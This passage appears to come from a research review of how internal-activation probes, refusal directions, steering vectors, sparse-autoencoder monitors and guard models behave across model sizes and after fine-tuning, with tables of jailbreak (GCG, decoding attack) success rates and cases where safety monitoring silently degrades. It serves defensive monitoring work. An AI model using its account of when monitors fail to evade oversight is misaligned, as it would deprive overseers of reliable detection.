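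Roy and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 400 million parameters have no reliable internal signal of a wrong answer. Their table doesn't fully support a size threshold, because the probe's best score in GPT-2 Small is slightly higher than in either of the two largest models.

Model size may also explain less of the difference between studies than it seems to. On the same set of real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probe had an AUROC of 0.755 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while McKenzie and colleagues' comparable probe reached about 0.96 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size could account for the gap.

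McKenzie and colleagues' average over six datasets includes the same conversations, so it gives a rough check on whether model size explains the gap. A drop of 0.205 on one dataset would lower the average by 0.034, but their average fell by only 0.029 between the two sizes. If size explained the whole gap, their smaller model would have had to do slightly better than the larger one on the other five datasets combined. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples and ran their model with 8-bit weights, so some of the gap probably comes from the method.

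### Does steering get easier?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also tested 23 of its two-way concepts in five sizes of Pythia. It calls a concept steerable if the logit lens gives the right word for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. The last column shows each concept's largest increase in the target word's probability, averaged across concepts.

| Model | Concepts called steerable | Average peak lens accuracy | Average steering effect |
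|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 23 | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 23 | 7.5% | 3.8 points |
| Pythia-1B | 7 of 23 | 8.7% | 2.2 points |
| Pythia-2.8B | 9 of 23 | 11.1% | 3.0 points |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9 of 23 | 11.8% | 3.7 points |

The number of concepts counted as steerable rises with model size and then levels off, but this count is based on output alignment, not on the result of steering. The study reports that the steering effect itself grew about 3.4-fold, but that increase depends entirely on the weak result for the smallest model. Steering already had as strong an effect on Pythia-410M as on Pythia-6.9B.

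The set of concepts that respond to steering is more consistent across model sizes than the strength of the effect. Lens accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a rank correlation of 0.88 with steering effects in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 with those in Llama-3.1-8B. Concepts that fail in both models account for part of this correlation. Engineers could still use a small model to shortlist concepts, but they would need to search for the right layer in the model they want to steer.

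Model size made no difference to correcting factual errors in Roy and colleagues' experiments. They took the direction that separates right from wrong answers and added it at one layer and one token position. They tried six strengths, and none corrected any of the wrong answers in any of the seven models. This test is demanding because a general direction for "wrong" doesn't contain the missing fact. Intervening at more layers or positions might work better.

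### Do larger models use their extra layers?

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of processing or divide the same processing into smaller steps. Valeriani and colleagues found some evidence of smaller steps. An input's nearest neighbours change more from one layer to the next in shallower models, which have to rearrange their representations in fewer layers to reach a similar result.

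Where a larger model's extra layers go seems to depend on the model family. In all three sizes of ESM-2, the dimension peak takes up roughly the first third of the network, about 4 of the smallest model's 12 layers and 12 of the largest model's 36. The early stage lengthens as the model gets deeper, so a fixed percentage of depth would carry over fairly well between sizes. In Wolfram and Schein's comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, the larger model's extra layers were mostly in the middle, so a fixed percentage would give a layer that is too deep for early features there.

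Cheng and colleagues suggest that analysing the input early leaves more layers for refining the prediction. Extra layers would then be useful even if abstract content stopped becoming more readable. However, the pruning experiments they cite suggest that models depend on some of these refinement layers more than others.

If representations change less from one layer to the next in deeper models, more neighbouring layers would hold nearly the same information. Placing a monitor one or two layers away from the best one should then matter less, but ten high-scoring layers would not provide ten independent signals.

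### Frontier models

The best-documented depth profiles for safety-relevant concepts come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Evidence from commercial models is much less detailed. Anthropic found emotion directions in the middle-to-late layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which matches the general pattern in smaller models, but deception and harmful intent may appear at different depths than emotions.

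The experiments behind the production probes don't show which depth works best, because Google DeepMind read only one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic compared how many layers to read in Claude Sonnet 4.

All three commercial models date from 2025, and larger or newer ones may differ. Roy and colleagues warn that even extrapolating from one large model to another is unsafe, and their two 7-billion-parameter models show why. A percentage from a smaller model is a reasonable place to start a search, but engineers need to test the layers again in the model they will monitor or steer.

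## Does the depth profile survive further training?

A probe for harmful requests usually still works at the same layer after developers fine-tune the model, but its cut-off may need adjusting. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotates, and the layer that best controls refusal can change.

### How the profile forms in pre-training

The early layers develop first. Valeriani and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension at five points in the training of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. After 10,000 of 500,000 steps, the peak in the early layers had already formed, while the rest of the curve still resembled that of an untrained model. The plateau fell to a much lower dimension between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. After that, the peak rose slightly and the plateau fell a little further.

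The largest Image GPT developed in a similar order. Its first peak in dimension appeared within the first 130,000 of a million training steps. The minimum at 40% depth deepened later, and a second peak emerged in the last third of the network. Valeriani and colleagues link the falling dimension to the emergence of semantic information. But their curves for remote homology and image classes come from finished models, so they don't show when during training either becomes readable.

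Skean and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-410M from the first training step to the last (step 143,000). The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase, which fits the idea that they mainly combine tokens into words. The middle layers changed most. Their entropy kept falling, and the path from one token's activation to the next became straighter. Since most monitors use activations from the middle layers, a layer search on an unfinished checkpoint may need to be repeated on the final model.

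Fine-tuning can shift the profile in either direction. Skean and colleagues examined two versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had adapted to produce embeddings. Compared with the original model, entropy was higher in the version with only unsupervised training and lower in the version that also had a supervised stage. We can't tell from either change whether an existing probe would still work.

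### Reusing a base model's probe

In October 2026, Tsatsos tested this directly on four base models (models not yet trained as chat assistants). Each has two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and applied it, unchanged and at the same layer, to both successors.

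The test prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which the same alarming words appear in both classes. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt it had not been trained on. The angle in the table is how far the safety direction turned. This direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Change after distillation | Angle | Change after instruction tuning | Angle |
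|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The safety direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The true losses could be somewhat larger than these estimates. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

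The result holds beyond the chosen layers. The safety direction rotated at every layer of every network, but when Tsatsos applied each layer's difference of means from the base model to the same layer of its successor, the largest loss was 0.030, at layer 24 of the distilled Llama model. For this concept, most of the depth profile survived both kinds of training.

Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, using 1,319 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones. Changing the model again had little effect, shifting AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.053. Even on the base models, the probes did worse than in the earlier test, scoring 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.64. Some of what carries over to the successor is therefore sensitivity to alarming language.

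The cut-off did not carry over as well. At the default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A small calculation shows how this can happen while the AUROC stays almost the same. If further training moves every activation by the same vector s, a probe's score becomes

w·(x + s) + b = (w·x + b) + w·s.

If all activations move by the same vector s, every score changes by the same amount, w·s. The ranking of prompts, and so the AUROC, does not change, but more harmless prompts can score above the cut-off. Real activations don't all move by the same vector, so this can be only part of the explanation.

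### Why a 30° turn costs so little

Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round, normally distributed clouds with the same spread, and their averages are d spreads apart. A probe that reads along the line between the averages sees the full separation d. If that line turns by an angle θ and the probe stays where it was, the probe sees

d_kept = d · cos θ.

The spread is the same in every direction, so only the separation shrinks. At 30°, cos θ is 0.87, so the probe keeps 87% of the separation.

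The loss looks even smaller when measured as AUROC. Since AUROC = Φ(d/√2), an AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation (d) of 2.09. A 30° turn multiplies the separation by 0.87, which reduces it to 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90, an estimated drop of about 0.03.

The measured losses on the distilled models were even smaller. The old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved at the same layer, while the angles alone predict 82% to 86%. Movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't change its output, so part of the turn may not have affected the old probe. This evidence is tentative, since the uncertainty for each model is at least 10 percentage points and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference from the prediction.

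Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than average or begins with "How". Distillation turned these by amounts comparable to the safety directions. Across the eight successors, the size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC, so the probe still needs to be tested even when the angle is known.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. The checkpoints' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Because the activations changed so little, these results don't show whether a probe survives reinforcement learning, and a longer or broader training run might alter a model much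 more.

### The layer that controls refusal

Further training can rotate a concept's direction, move the layer where a probe or steering vector works best, or change how strongly a layer affects the output. Tsatsos kept each probe at the layer used for the base model and read activations without steering them. The results show that the old layer still works for detection, but not that it is still the best layer or that steering there would have the same effect.

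In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied chat models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They chose a refusal direction in each model before and after fine-tuning. Like Arditi and colleagues, they did this by testing candidates from many layers and token positions for their effect on refusal. They then compared the layers those directions came from.

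| Chat model | Fine-tuned for | Layer before | Layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Medicine | 14 of 32 (44%) | 13 (41%) |
| Llama-2-7B | Law | 14 of 32 (44%) | 12 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | Finance | 14 of 32 (44%) | 12 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | Medicine | 31 of 42 (74%) | 21 (50%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | Finance | 31 of 42 (74%) | 31 (74%) |

The selected token position also changed in four of the five cases. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the selection used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. If layers 21 and 31 of the Gemma model work about equally well, a few prompts could determine which one is selected.

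Chhabra and colleagues then asked which direction to use for restoring refusal in the medical Llama model, and at which layer. Instead of adding a vector during each run, they changed the weights W that write the layer's output:

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·W,

where r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. For an input x, this adds α·(r·Wx)·r to the output, so it amplifies whatever the layer already writes along the refusal direction. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded. GCG appends an optimised string of characters to the request, and the decoding attack manipulates how the model picks its next tokens.

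| Source of the direction | Changed layer | GCG success | Decoding attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | n/a | 31% | 18.4% |
| Base chat model | 13 | 4% | 10.8% |
| Base chat model | 14 | 20% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 13 | 25% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 27% | 18.6% |

The best combination used the old direction at the new layer, but it slightly raised the decoding attack's success rate, from 1.4% to 2.8%, when the prompt used the normal chat template. The results come from one fine-tuned model and 100 harmful requests. Layers 13 and 14 are adjacent, so the large gap between them under GCG could be partly due to chance in the attack's search.

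Measurements inside the model help explain why refusal weakened. At layer 13, harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together along both the old and the new refusal direction, and the layer's output along each had fallen by about a quarter. This drop came almost entirely from a weaker signal from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. Comparing only the refusal layer's weights before and after fine-tuning would therefore miss the cause.

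The base model's direction also transferred to the other fine-tuned models. Chhabra and colleagues refined the method to act mainly on harmful inputs and tuned its strength for each model. Across all five models, GCG's success rate fell from 31–66% to 0–47%, while the models' refusal rate on harmless requests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, likewise took one direction from an aligned model and applied it to many of its public derivatives. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, the direction raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points that the derivatives had lost. Before this, the fine-tuned models ranged from 14 points less safe than the aligned model to 6 points safer, so we can't tell whether a model became less safe just from knowing that it was fine-tuned.

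### Different training methods, different refusal layers

How developers teach refusal can also affect which layers carry it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests by three methods: imitating good answers, imitating answers preceded by written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

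In all three models, the three methods produced refusal directions that differed from each other and from the base model's. Plain imitation and ORPO gave the most similar directions, though in Gemma the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. The reasoning version's direction differed more from both. According to Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, the earlier study *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found that post-training changes the refusal direction, but that it preserves representations of knowledge.

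Another measure is the gap between the average harmful and harmless activations at each layer, divided by the average activation length. After plain imitation or ORPO, this gap peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. The training method can therefore change the depth profile for refusal, even when the base model is the same.

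The best layers for steering moved as well. In Gemma, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered towards refusal at the five layers with the largest gap. After plain imitation, these were layers 27 to 31, and steering there reduced jailbreak success by 8 percentage points. After training with reasoning, they were layers 22 to 26, and the reduction was 18.8 points. Steering the five layers where activation patching had the largest effect, which were mostly near the output, worked less well in both cases, with reductions of 4.6 and 5.8 points. A layer can therefore strongly affect refusal under patching and still be a poor place to add a vector.

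The side effects of steering also varied between models. Accuracy on MMLU questions stayed stable in Gemma but fell to between 0% and 4% in all three trained versions of Llama. In Qwen, accuracy collapsed when steering used the layers with the largest gap, so some of Qwen's apparent gain in safety may come from damage to the model.

The training data were imperfectly matched across methods, although Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe them as matched. The two imitation methods used 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset, so differences between ORPO and the other methods could partly reflect the data. This problem affects the comparison between plain imitation and imitation with reasoning less, because both used the same mix of prompts.

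### Do safety layers arise only through alignment?

Training can reshape refusal considerably, but middle and later layers already distinguish many harmful requests before a model becomes a chat assistant. Tsatsos's base-model probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The ability of chat models' middle "safety layers" to detect harmful requests therefore doesn't come only from alignment training. Tsatsos also cites work by Arditi, Kissane and their colleagues that found structure related to refusal in base models.

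Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also suggest that their models had already learned harmfulness concepts in pre-training, because patching the first layer affected refusal in all but one of the trained models. But patching that early may simply replace harmful words with harmless ones.

Alignment may instead connect an existing representation of harm to refusal. Researchers could test this by applying the procedure for locating safety layers to both a base model and its aligned successor. They would have to choose the base model carefully, because some developers include conversations in pre-training, so a supposedly unaligned model may already have been trained on many refusals.

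### Do sparse autoencoders transfer from base to chat models?

Some monitors read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so operators would like to keep it when the model changes. Early results were mixed. As Tsatsos reports, Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. On the first-generation Gemma 2B, however, the autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

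*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from three families at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth, measuring the share of variance that the dictionaries' reconstructions failed to explain. Switching from web text to conversations raised this share by about 5 percentage points, more than the further 2 to 3 points added by switching from the base model to the chat model. The dictionaries transferred well at all three depths.

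Even so, the two versions of a model can activate different features on the same input. Galichin and colleagues compared how the two versions of each model represent identical tokens. The cosine similarity between the two representations was below 0.9 for 13% of tokens at the early layers, 17% at the middle layers and 13% at the late layers. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both.

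For refusal, the difference between the base and chat models was large enough to decide whether an intervention worked. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues used a base-model dictionary for layer 15 of 26 and picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. They then combined each set into a direction and used it to intervene in the chat model.

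| Features chosen from | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 70% | Under 5% |
| Chat model | About 10% | About 50% |

The dictionary remained useful, but the list of relevant features did not. Part of the mismatch could come from the prompt format, because the chat model was read at the end of its chat template and the base model at a plain line break.

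A fixed dictionary can also help operators find what changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs every checkpoint through the same autoencoder and defines the drift of feature f as

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

where ā_f is the feature's average activation, 0 is the base model and T is the last training step. A positive value means that training made the feature more active. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features at layer 25. Checking which features moved most could therefore tell an operator whether an update touched the ones a monitor uses.

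### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

The most severe reported failure was in guard models, which operators sometimes fine-tune for a particular field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions. They then counted how many of 20 harmful prompts the models refused and measured how well the last layer separated harmful from harmless prompts. Their separation score is the distance between the two class averages divided by the sum of the spreads within the classes.

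| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. The results only weakly support this. The three models behaved quite differently, and Llama Guard refused more often after fine-tuning, going from one of 20 prompts (5%) to three (15%). The researchers also looked for refusal phrases, although guard models normally output a label such as "unsafe". This may be why they classed 90% of the original Llama Guard's answers as neither refusal nor compliance.

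The Granite Guardian result may have a simpler explanation, such as a numerical fault that set all the new activations to zero. After fine-tuning, the distance between the class averages was 0.00, and so was the cosine similarity between old and new activations. All-zero activations would produce exactly these values, and a fault would also explain why every answer was unclassifiable. Repeating the run at higher numerical precision would help to distinguish a fault from a gradual loss of safety.

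The evidence for WildGuard is better. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% on four standard benchmarks, with another guard model as the judge. Yet the separation at WildGuard's last layer hardly changed, so a probe there might not have detected that its behaviour had got worse.

Hossain and colleagues report that activations moved most in the late layers. However, they tested only layers 20, 24, 28 and 31 of WildGuard's 32, and they measured movement as an absolute distance, which tends to exaggerate changes near the output, where activations have larger norms.

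### What to re-measure after an update

The cut-off is the first thing to check, because it can fail while the AUROC looks normal. Operators can run the old probe on recent harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, and count the alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 requests will produce about 10 alarms, give or take 3. A sample of 100 will produce about one, which is too few to tell a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

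Next, they can compare the old probe with a new one on the same labelled examples. In Tsatsos's experiments, a new probe at the same layer would have raised the successor's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the change ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.06. Retraining is therefore worth trying but not always necessary. Testing a few other layers at the same time would show whether the best depth has moved.

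After further training, steering requires a new search over layers, with side effects measured at each. The search should include the old direction, which worked better than the new one in the medical Llama model. For a monitor built on sparse autoencoder features, the evidence supports keeping the dictionary but reselecting the features using the new model's activations. An operator who fine-tunes a guard model should test its output labels on a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning.

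All of this evidence concerns harmful requests and refusal. The studies did not test whether probes for deception, sycophancy or high stakes still work after an update, so operators who rely on those probes should repeat the full layer search.
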